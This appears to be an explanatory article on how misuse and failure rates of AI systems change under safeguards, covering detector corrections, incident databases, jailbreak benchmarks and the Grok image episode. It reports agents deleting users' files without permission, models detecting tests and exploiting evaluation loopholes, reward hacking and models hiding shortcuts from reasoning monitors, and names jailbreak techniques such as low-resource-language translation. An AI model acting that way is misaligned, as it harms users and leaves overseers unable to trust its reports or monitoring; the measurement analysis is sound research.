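# How misuse and failure rates of AI systems respond to safeguards over time

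## What is a misuse or failure rate, and what would make it change?

The misuse rate of an AI system is the number of times people succeed in using it to do harm, divided by a stated amount of use. The failure rate is the number of the system's own unintended errors and harmful actions, also divided by a stated amount of use. People use both rates to decide whether to release a system, how closely to watch it and what to repair first. Either rate can change as developers add filters and fix faults, as attackers look for ways around the filters, or when a new model replaces the old one, which may happen within months. People often quote each rate as a single figure, but a time series can show these changes. It is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, usually with a model of how the rate changes from one to the next.

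### The basic terms

Intent separates misuse from failure. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write a convincing fake letter from a bank is misusing it. If a travel assistant books a flight for the wrong day, that is a failure, because nobody intended the mistake. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also separate malicious use from malfunctions, and add a third group for effects on society at large, such as those on the labour market. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for people who audit AI systems, separates attacks from unintentional failures because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. A system may also knowingly act against its developer's intent, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls misalignment and separates from both misuse and accident. Such cases still belong in the failure rate, since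 no user set out to cause the harm.

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent misuse or failure. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as the one for the bank letter. They also filter inputs and outputs, ban accounts, limit access and fix known faults. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, the fraudster might get the bank letter by asking again and saying it is a prop for a film.

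Testers measure jailbreaks by the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks in a test that obtain the forbidden result. If 30 of 200 attempts work, the rate is 15%. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave 264 harmful requests to eight openly downloadable models, first plainly and then wrapped in known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. Neither number is a misuse rate, because the testers chose the requests, partly because at least two of twelve models had answered them unsafely in a screening round, and the test did not measure how many real users try such things. Researchers also disagree on what counts as success. Maple and colleagues point out that some studies count any reply that is not a refusal, while others require a reply that fulfils the harmful purpose.

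That leaves exposure, the amount of use in which an event could have occurred. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest measuring it in miles driven for self-driving vehicles and in calls to the algorithm for software. The choice of measure can change the rate a good deal. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but that only 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Without a measure of exposure, a count of events can't be turned into a rate. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, assembled 9,001 AI incidents from public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. Because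 the use of AI grew enormously over that period, this count doesn't show whether a given amount of use became more or less dangerous.

### Taking the rate apart

A count of misuses is a product of three things:

successful misuses = requests × share that are hostile × share of those that succeed

What a company or a database records is smaller again:

recorded misuses = successful misuses × share detected

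Suppose a system receives one million requests in a month, 1 in 1,000 of them is hostile, and 5% of the hostile ones succeed. That makes 1,000 hostile requests and 50 misuses. The developer then installs a filter that cuts the success rate to 2.5%, but in the same month hostile requests double to 2,000. There are still 50 misuses, even though the filter worked as intended.

The table adds two further cases and assumes that the developer at first detects 40% of successful misuses.

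| Case | Requests | Hostile share | Success share | Misuses | Misuses per million requests | Share detected | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 50 | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Filter halves success, hostile requests double | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 50 | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Ordinary users bring total requests to two million | 2,000,000 | 0.05% | 5% | 50 | 25 | 40% | 20 |
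| Detection doubles | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 50 | 50 | 80% | 40 |

In the third case, the misuse rate halves without any safeguard, because harmless use has grown. In the fourth, the number of records doubles only because somebody looked harder.

The misuse rate *m* is the hostile share *h* times the success share *s*, so the change in log *m* is the change in log *h* plus the change in log *s*. If one share halves while the other doubles, the misuse rate stays the same. An attack success rate from a test is evidence only about *s*. A forecast of misuse also needs *h*, for which the evidence is thin. Bengio and colleagues note that harms such as AI-assisted fraud are well documented, but systematic data on how common they are remain limited.

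The success share is an average over different people. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 hostile requests come from novices, who succeed 1% of the time, and 100 come from skilled attackers, who succeed 41% of the time. That gives 9 + 41 = 50 misuses, a success share of 5%. If a new safeguard makes every novice give up, misuses fall to 41, but the success share of the remaining attacks rises to 41%. Someone who watched only that share would wrongly conclude that the safeguard had failed.

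Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the risk from cyberattacks into a longer chain of factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. For nine kinds of attack, they estimated how AI assistance would change each factor, and no single factor dominated. The inputs were judgements by experts and by language models standing in for experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Still, the model shows how much of the risk depends on factors other than the share of attempts that succeed.

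The failure rate similarly depends on the share of tasks that meet difficult conditions and the share of those that go wrong. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. If, for example, 1 in 10,000 short conversations and 10 in 10,000 long ones go wrong, an increase in long conversations from 10% to 30% of all use would raise the overall failure rate from 1.9 to 3.7 per 10,000, even with no change to the model.

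### Four shapes over time

Even when the rate of misuse is fixed, the count varies from month to month. If 50 misuses a month are expected and they arise independently, chance alone moves the count by about seven in either direction (the square root of 50), so counts of 43 one month and 58 the next are compatible with an unchanged rate. Counts that keep returning to the same mean indicate a fixed rate.

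*Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models* (Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson, 2021), a guide for researchers who evaluate health policies, describes three ways an intervention can break that pattern. A step change is a sudden, lasting shift to a new level. A ramp is a change of slope, so that the series starts to climb or fall steadily. A pulse is a sudden change after which the series returns to its earlier level. A filter that keeps working would produce a step down, while a run of small repairs would look more like a ramp. If a developer blocks a popular jailbreak and its users find a new wording two weeks later, the result is a pulse, but nobody could distinguish it from a step during those two weeks.

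The timing of a change can also be misleading, because people may respond to a safeguard before it is in place. Schaffer and colleagues report that prescriptions for the sedative alprazolam began to fall after Australian authorities announced restrictions but before the restrictions took effect. Users of an AI system who hear of a coming ban may likewise leave early, or rush to use what will be banned.

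A yearly average doesn't show any of these shapes. Suppose two systems each handle 100,000 tasks a month. System A fails 23 times in January and two fewer times each month after that, until it fails once in December. System B does the reverse, rising from one failure in January to 23 in December. Both finish the year with 144 failures in 1.2 million tasks, or 12 per 100,000. A buyer who saw only the yearly figure would have no reason to prefer either system, but in December B fails 23 times as often as A.

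Engineers have long faced this problem with machines that they repair and return to use. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, describes the usual notation, in which λ(*t*) is the rate of failure at time *t*. This rate is constant for a stable system, falls for an improving one and rises for a deteriorating one. The yearly average is the area under λ(*t*) divided by the length of the year, so a falling curve and its rising mirror image have the same average. Lindqvist credits Harold Ascher and Harry Feingold, whose 1984 book was long the main reference on the subject, with using simple examples to show how wrong conclusions can be when an analyst ignores a trend in the times between failures.

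### When a single figure is enough

A single figure is easy to compute and explain, and it lets a buyer rank two products that went through the same test. It is also correct when neither the system nor its use changes. Lindqvist reports a recipe that starts with a test for trend, and if the test finds none, the analyst can use simpler, well-established methods. A single figure also suits scarce data. Three serious failures in a year may be enough for a rough average, but a trend fitted to them would be mostly noise.

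Few AI products go long without a change in the system or how people use it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), a test of tools that flag harmful prompts, describes its results as "just a snapshot in time" because developers update models so often. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that new safeguards and an updated model had cut undesired replies in conversations about self-harm and suicide by 65% relative to the mid-August version, so an average rate over that period would not describe either version. Use also changes, and Hong and colleagues say that a common cause of prediction errors is a mismatch between the data a system learned from and the setting it works in.

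The points in a series can be compared only if they were all measured the same way. The average rise in unsafe replies under attack was 19.8 percentage points in an early release of the MLCommons benchmark and 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this fall as direct evidence of safer models, because the models tested, the requests, the attacks and the automated judge had all changed. For the three smaller models in version 1.0, the rise was about 21 points, close to the earlier result.

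A single misuse or failure rate is defensible when it is reported with the system version, the period and a description of the use it covers. An average across versions is defensible only if someone has first checked that the rate did not change between them.

### Attackers react, faults do not

Misuse and failure may need different models, mainly because an attacker responds to a filter, while a bug in a date calculation does not respond to the engineer looking for it. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how to divide a limited budget among sites that need protection. The best policy puts the money into priority sites when the threat is chance, but into the most vulnerable sites when it is an adversary, because an intelligent opponent would strike there.

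The same holds for a filter that catches 95% of known jailbreaks. If attackers picked their wording at random, the filter would cut successful attacks by 95%. But they can search for the 5% that get through and share them. The share of attacks that succeed is therefore not constant, and depends on what the safeguard was last month and how long people have had to study it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, found that developers report slowly falling success rates for prompt injection, which uses specially designed inputs to circumvent safeguards, but that attackers allowed ten tries still got through about half the time. If the tries were independent, a success chance of just under 7% per try would produce that result, but real attackers learn from each refusal, so their tries are probably not independent.

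Adaptation also changes whom a safeguard affects. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), on the use of AI in judging scientific papers, argues that sophisticated participants may adapt to a safeguard while its false alarms continue to burden ordinary users. It recommends judging a safeguard partly by how behaviour changes after its introduction.

Security researchers have nevertheless tried to borrow the engineers' methods. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* tentatively treats a breach as the counterpart of a system failure. One difficulty is choosing the measure of exposure. Hours of operation suit a machine that wears out, but a break-in depends on how hard someone tries. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* discusses a proposal to measure breaches against the attacker's effort, including education, skill and experience.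 The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, similarly times how long its experts need to find a jailbreak.

Accidental failure rates are easier to extrapolate, but only while the system stays unchanged. Repairs can lower the rate as engineers remove faults, which statisticians call reliability growth and have models for. A repair can also leave a machine no better than it was just before it broke, which Lindqvist calls minimal repair. And changes to an AI model can create faults in behavior the developer wasn't trying to change. The *Second Key Update* describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers further trained them to write insecure code. Each new version therefore needs a new estimate, even if the previous version's failure rate had been falling.

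Misalignment makes the contrast between misuse and failure less clear. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a system's failure rate depends on whether it detects a test, the rate can fall in the laboratory but stay the same in real use. A failure-rate model designed for bugs in date calculations doesn't account for this.

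## When does a recorded rate mislead about the true one?

A recorded rate depends on how people count as well as on what happened. A company's count of misuse can rise because use grows, detection improves, the company widens its definition of misuse, or users become more willing to report what they see. In a laboratory test, a new judge may score the same answers differently. None of these changes makes a given amount of use more dangerous.

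Dividing by exposure removes the effect of growing use. The other causes need separate corrections, and there is a formula that corrects for detector errors.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so developers use automatic detectors, often AI models themselves, to flag suspected misuse. Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Its sensitivity is the share of actual misuse that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless use that it flags by mistake. The flagged rate therefore has two parts:

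flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it makes errors.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations and catches 80% of misuse. In January it flags 0.30% of all conversations. Subtracting the false positive rate leaves 0.20%, and dividing that by 79.9% (the catch rate minus the false positive rate) gives a true misuse rate of about 0.25%. The developer then improves the detector so that it catches 95% of misuse with the same false positive rate, and in June it flags 0.32%. The true rate is now 0.22% divided by 94.9%, or about 0.23%. The recorded rate has risen by about 7% even though misuse has fallen by about the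 same percentage.

That conclusion is very sensitive to small changes in the false positive rate, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 400 to 1. If the new detector also has a slightly lower false positive rate, 0.08% instead of 0.1%, misuse hasn't fallen at all. The table shows this case and another in which users learn to disguise their requests, so that the old detector catches only 60% of misuse. In the second case, flags fall by a sixth although misuse is unchanged.

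| Case | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flagged | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 80% | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.25% |
| New detector | 95% | 0.10% | 0.32% | 0.23% |
| New detector with fewer false alarms | 95% | 0.08% | 0.32% | 0.25% |
| Old detector, disguised requests | 60% | 0.10% | 0.25% | 0.25% |

Measuring the error rates this precisely takes a lot of work. If people check 10,000 conversations that they know to be harmless, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% will flag about ten of them, give or take three by chance, so the estimate could easily be 0.07% or 0.13%. Getting the typical error down to 0.01 percentage points would take about 100,000 harmless conversations. Sensitivity is hard to measure because someone has to find the misuse that the detector missed. In a random sample of 10,000 conversations, a true rate of 0.25% means 25 misuses, of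 which the old detector would miss five, too few to give a good estimate of the share it misses.

The rarer a behaviour is, the larger the share of flags that are false. At a true rate of 0.05%, OpenAI's figure for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, the old detector in the example would flag 0.14% of messages, and about seven in ten flags would be false. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran automatic raters on 50,000 random user prompts from AI Studio, the company's tool for developers, and warn that many of the flags are likely false positives. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, 50,000 harmless prompts would produce about 50 false flags, so a behaviour with 60 flags might have occurred only a dozen times. Estimates of how many sexualised images the chatbot Grok produced in early 2026 also depend on a classifier's errors.

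The formula assumes that the detector makes errors as often in use as it did when it was tested. That becomes less true with time, because attackers invent jailbreaks that the detector's makers had not seen. A developer who keeps using last year's sensitivity will underestimate misuse by more each month. The formula gives a negative number when the flagged rate is below the assumed false positive rate. Unless this happens by chance, the false positive rate is out of date or was wrong to begin with.

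### Incident counts without exposure

For most public counts of AI incidents, nobody knows what share of incidents people notice and report, so such a formula can't be applied. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) uses figures from the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor counts both incidents and hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm. It recorded about 20 a month in 2018, more than 500 a month by late 2023, and a peak of 844 in early 2024.

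The rise from 20 to 844 is 42-fold, or roughly a doubling every year. Some of this comes from comparing an average with a peak, and the rise from 2018 to the level of late 2023 is closer to 25-fold. ChatGPT and its rivals appeared during these years, and far more people used AI and wrote about it. If use and the share of incidents that reached the news each grew about fivefold, the count would have risen 25-fold even if uses went wrong at the same rate.

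Cebrian and colleagues extended the series to 2030 with exponential smoothing, which gives the most weight to recent observations and progressively less to older ones. In the simplest version, the new level might be 30% of the latest count plus 70% of the previous level. If the level is 500 and the next month brings 844 incidents, the level rises to about 603. Fuller versions also smooth the slope and carry it forward. The researchers present three scenarios:

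- With unchecked adoption of AI, incidents could exceed 2,500 a month by 2030.
- With regulation that slows growth but doesn't stop it, they reach around 1,000 a month.
- With strong oversight, they decline after 2025 and may end up below the level of 2024.

Smoothing a series of counts can't show what regulation would do, so the link between each scenario and a policy is an assumption. The forecasts also differ widely, with the middle one 18% above the peak the monitor had recorded by early 2024 and the highest about three times that peak.

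Their data end in October 2024, and a fair comparison would need later counts from the same monitor, collected in the same way. Counts from a different database can't replace them. Allmendinger and colleagues assembled 9,001 incidents over more than ten years, an average of about 70 a month. At its peak rate, the OECD monitor would record more than that total in eleven months. Such a gap can easily arise when two groups define an incident differently or search different sources.

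Even later counts from the same monitor would mainly test a forecast of how many incidents get recorded. That forecast suits the question Cebrian and colleagues asked, which was whether supervisors would receive more reports than they could handle. An office that receives 1,000 reports a month needs the same staff whether or not use has doubled. Total harm also depends on the number of incidents, but a buyer who wants to know whether an AI product has become safer to use needs the incident rate.

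The way supervisors handle reports may also change how many arrive. Cebrian and colleagues assume in their simulation that 25 reports a month come from the public, 12 from organised testing events and 5 from experts. They found that supervisors who deal with the highest-priority risks first tend to favour the experts' reports, and they warn that this may discourage the public from reporting. If the public sent half as many reports, the monthly total would fall by 30%, from 42 to 29.5, and the recorded series would improve because people had stopped reporting problems.

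### Nearly 700 cases of disobedient AI

One count from 2026 does rise steeply. In March, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a study funded by the UK AI Security Institute. According to oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, its researchers found 698 incidents of "scheming" in transcripts that people had shared on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026, and the number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*, the study counted cases where systems acted against their users' intentions, took covert or deceptive actions, or both. Some of the systems deleted emails and files without permission.

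Common Dreams, a news site, reported that chatbots were scheming "nearly five times as often as they did in October". The study can't support that claim, because nobody counted how many tasks people gave to AI systems in October or March. The number of transcripts can't substitute for that count, since people are much more likely to post a conversation in which an agent deleted their files than one in which it booked a table. News reports also disagree on how many transcripts there were. oracore.dev gives more than 180,000 and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East over 18,000, so the incidents make up either 0.4% or 3.9% of them.

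The recorded count is roughly a product:

recorded incidents = tasks × share that go wrong × share that users post × share that researchers find

If the number of tasks doubled and users became 50% more likely to post, those two changes would explain a threefold rise. The share of tasks that go wrong would then have to rise by 63% to account for the full increase of about 4.9 times. These inputs are invented, but they show how much of the increase could come from greater use and more frequent posting. Growth in use alone could explain all of it only if use grew very fast, by 37% every month for the five months from October to March. Some rise in the share of tasks that go wrong is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown.

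The same team has since continued the series as the Loss of Control Observatory. Digital Trends' *A new watchdog is tracking when AI goes rogue* (2026) reports more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double the number in June, and over 1,600 in all. The increase could be due to the release of a popular new agent or to publicity that prompted more people to post. The Observatory says that its total is probably too low, because it counts only what people post on X. The trend would still be right if the Observatory missed the same share of cases every month, but that share may change.

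These rises are only weak evidence against the scenario in which incidents decline after 2025. The Observatory follows one kind of behaviour on one social network, while the OECD monitor covers many kinds of harm. The two also count in different units, since a single entry in the OECD monitor, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), describes the whole study of nearly 700 cases.

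A count without exposure can still show that a behaviour happens outside the laboratory, which matters here because the researchers had previously seen reports of some of these behaviours only from experiments. Once someone has checked the cases, the count also gives a minimum for the true number. It can also show which kinds of harm make up a growing share of the total, as long as people have not become more likely to report one kind.

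### The same answers under different judges

Laboratory tests avoid the problem of exposure because the testers know how many attacks they tried, but the testers still have to decide which attacks worked. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three openly downloadable models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. A classifier, trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, gives each answer a risk score. A larger language model checks whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

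One of the attacks translates the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu or Guarani, which are rare in training data, then translates the answer back into English. Of the 150 cases (50 requests on each of three models), keyword matching counted 144 as successes, the classifier 94 and the language model 4.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
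| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Much of the disagreement over translation arises because some answers merely repeat the request in English. Nguyen and colleagues found 31 of these among 50 answers they read from one of the models, which had apparently treated the message as a translation exercise. Keyword matching counts such an answer as a successful attack because it contains no refusal, but the answer is of no use to anyone who wants to do harm. For the other attacks, it's harder to say which scoring method is right. The classifier is stricter than the language model on the science-fiction story and far more lenient on translation, so neither is consistently stricter. Nguyen and colleagues say that finding the mistakes would take independent labels for individual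 answers.

A judge is a kind of detector, so the correction formula could be applied to its scores, but its error rates depend on the attack. If we treat the language model's verdicts as correct, keyword matching has a false positive rate of at least 96% on the translated requests, but only between 5% and 14% on the same requests in plain English. A correction that used one false positive rate for both would become inaccurate if the mix of attacks changed.

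The number of tries also affects the recorded rate. Llama 2 refused all 50 requests when the researchers asked plainly and took a single answer. When they generated 100 answers to each unchanged request, keyword matching found at least one success for every request, and the language model found at least one for half of them. Changing how the tries are made can even reverse a ranking. On the model Vicuna, a rewriting attack led the science-fiction story by 32 percentage points, but it trailed by 50 after the researchers changed the number of answers and how the rewriting searched.

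A developer who switched from keyword matching to a language model to judge answers between two yearly reports could therefore announce a large improvement in safety without changing its product. Saving the old answers and scoring them again with the new judge avoids this problem. If last year's answers score 30% under the old judge and 12% under the new one, this year's 10% should be compared with the 12%.

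### When a safeguard spoils its own measurement

The safeguard itself can also change the measurement, at the same time as it changes the true rate. A filter that blocks a request before the model answers leaves no answer to examine, so no one can tell from the log whether the request would have worked. A ban may send a fraudster to another company's chatbot, where the first company records nothing. Worse, people or models may learn to avoid whatever triggers the detector.

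Google reported a clear example in October 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for bad behaviour, usually with another model. One such behaviour is reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut, such as writing a program that only passes the tests instead of one that works. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. During that training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

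According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and not part of any released model. The 61% refers to how often words related to hacking appeared in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26%.

For a rough reconstruction from these figures, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the signs in its solutions track the real number, so that it took 126 by the end. A monitor that catches every shortcut the model mentions, and no others, would find 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. It would record a 10% fall, and a simple count of suspicious words would suggest a 61% fall, although under these assumptions shortcuts rose by 26%. In the correction formula's terms, the penalty lowered the monitor's sensitivity from 89% to 64%.

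Google also did a similar run in which the penalty could no longer act on the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less. It is weaker evidence that the penalty made the model take more of them, because the 26% rise may have happened anyway as the model got better at earning reward.

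In *CoT Monitoring*, published in March 2025, OpenAI researchers had one language model read another's reasoning during coding tasks, and found that this could catch far more shortcuts than looking at actions and outputs alone. They then deliberately made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Light training produced more capable and better-behaved agents. With heavier training, the agents learned to hide their intentions and kept taking shortcuts. A rate based only on the monitor's verdicts would have made the heavier training look successful too.

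The usual defence is to keep at least one measurement separate from training and enforcement. In Google's case, the solutions served this purpose. Google's report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, says the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks such training has not yet damaged monitoring much, but that monitoring is getting harder for other reasons. A company that watches for misuse can keep a separate measurement by having people label a small random sample of conversations each month and never using those labels to ban users or tune the filter.

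A monitor may become less sensitive when the developer replaces the model, even if the monitor itself has not changed. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models. If a monitor catches a smaller share of each new model's failures, the recorded failure rate will fall with each release even if the true rate stays the same. Developers would have to measure the monitor's sensitivity again for each model, for example by planting known failures and counting how many it catches.

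### A jailbreak rating with a moving baseline

Some measures move by design. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft system for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Forum is taking comments until December 21. The system gives each jailbreak four scores:

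- Capability gain is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do.
- Capability scope is the range of tasks for which it works.
- Ease of deployment is how little skill and effort it takes to use.
- Ease of discovery is how easily someone could find it.

Each score runs from 0 to 3, and together the scores give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it limits how far the other scores can move the rating in either direction, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It is 3 if the jailbroken model can do about as much as it could without safeguards, and 0 if the attacker could do the same with existing tools. For example, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic adds little, because criminals already sell that service.

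A jailbreak's severity is rated against the tools that exist on the day of the rating, so a zero in 2026 won't mean the same as a zero in 2028. A similar draft that Anthropic published in July illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. Every security scanner now detects the flaw, so a jailbreak with the same result would score zero today.

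Rating jailbreaks by what they let attackers do beyond existing tools makes sense for deciding which to fix first. But the ratings are hard to compare over time. Suppose testers find ten jailbreaks in 2026, and six of them do things that no existing tool can. If free tools can match four of those six by 2028, the same ten jailbreaks would then produce only two scores above zero, even though the safeguards would have let through exactly as much as before.

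To measure a trend, one could score each year's jailbreaks twice, once against current tools and once against the tools available on a fixed date, such as November 2026. The fixed baseline would show whether safeguards were letting through more powerful abilities, and the current one would show how much each jailbreak adds to an attacker's options. The two scores could diverge widely because current tools include other companies' AI models. If one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other developers' models add less and score lower against current tools, even though attackers are better off.

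## What happened to misuse when a safeguard was introduced?

Outsiders can seldom count misuse before and after a new safeguard, because most chatbot conversations are private. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was an exception in the winter of 2025–26. Users of the social network X, which xAI owns, could reply to a photo and ask Grok's account to change it, and Grok posted the result publicly. Many asked it to undress women and children. X restricted the feature twice within a week, and outside researchers took measurements before and after.

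### From 311,762 images to 4.4 million

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, the account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2026) dates the surge from 29 December, shortly after Musk announced a feature for editing any image on X with one click.

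These totals include harmless images, so they measure exposure. Neither source estimates the share of sexualised images before the surge, so the sources don't show whether the misuse rate also changed.

Conger and colleagues estimate in The New York Times that at least 41% of the images posted during the surge, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center puts the sexualised share at 65%, or just over three million of the 4.6 million images it counts for 29 December to 8 January. The newspaper ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center used an AI tool on a random sample of 20,000 images to find photorealistic people of either sex and any age who were in sexual positions, wore underwear or swimwear, or had sexual fluids on them.

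Chance explains almost none of the gap, because a random sample of 20,000 images estimates the Center's share to within about 0.7 percentage points. Part of the gap exists because the Center's share includes images of men. In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined a different sample of Grok's images and found that 81% of the images showing people in minimal attire, such as bikinis, showed women. If the same was true of the Center's sample, excluding men would lower its share from 65% to about 53%. The other 12 points probably come from classifier errors and from differences in where each group drew the line between sexualised and ordinary pictures.

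Neither share is exactly a misuse rate. The Center didn't look at the prompts, so it can't say how many of the people pictured had agreed. Bouchaud's data suggest that many had not, since 97.5% of replies that mentioned Grok were under someone else's post, although this figure includes people who only wanted a question answered. The estimate for children is also rough, because the Center extrapolated from 101 images in its sample to about 23,000, and sampling error alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

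According to Fortune (2026), deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh found that Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours in early January, or 85% of all the images it made. That implies a total of about 7,900 images an hour, whereas the newspaper's count of 4.4 million in nine days averages about 20,000 an hour. Oh and the newspaper probably counted different sets of posts, so their figures don't belong in one series.

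### Two restrictions in one week

On 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app stayed free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked all users, including paying subscribers, from using the account to edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. But Matthews (2026), a reporter for The Washington Times, writes that people without a subscription could still edit images on the afternoon of 15 January.

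AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) compares Bouchaud's sample with a later one, and Wired's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* (2026) gives two of Oh's hourly counts. NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent* gives the results of a test in which Reuters reporters asked the Grok chatbot to edit photos of themselves and one another to show them in sexual or humiliating poses.

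| Date | Restriction or result | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December–1 January | 53% of images on X show people in minimal attire | AI Forensics |
| 7 January | Over 7,700 sexualised images an hour on X | Oh |
| 8–9 January | X limits image generation to paying users | |
| Around 9 January | Over 1,500 harmful images an hour on X | Oh |
| 13–14 January | Below 10% of images on X show people in minimal attire | AI Forensics |
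| 14 January | X announces its block | |
| 14–16 January | Chatbot complies with 45 of 55 prompts | Reuters |
| 27–28 January | Chatbot complies with 29 of 43 prompts | Reuters |

The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell by more than four fifths, but most of the drop came before X announced its block. The paywall may explain this early drop, because it changed who used the tool. Verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had already been making mostly harmless images, removing everyone else would have lowered the share even without a filter.

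That could explain the whole fall only if verified users behaved very differently from everyone else, with minimal attire in just 10% of their images against 65% of everyone else's. Sexualised images would then have dropped by 96% as soon as the paywall began, from 7,700 an hour to about 320. Oh's lower count was still 1,500 an hour, a drop of about 80%. That is close to the 78% drop one would expect if verified users had behaved like everyone else and carried on as before.

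The paywall probably cut the number of images, and something else cut the sexualised share a few days later. An unannounced filter best explains that second drop. *Grok'd*, a quick analysis by the research group CIR of about 1,600 requests from a single hour on 7 January, found that more than half used similar or repeated wording, which a simple filter could catch. However, CIR searched by keyword, so its collection favours such requests. Users may also have become more careful after 12 January, when Britain's regulator Ofcom opened an investigation and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. These explanations are tentative because AI Forensics doesn't give the size of its later sample and Wired doesn't say exactly when Oh took the lower count.

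After 14 January, Grok's account on X largely ignored requests for bikini images, but Conger and colleagues found that it still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The chatbot itself still complied much more often, with 82% of the Reuters prompts in mid-January and 67% two weeks later, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused them all. Reuters could not tell whether the drop came from a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness. With so few prompts, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten.

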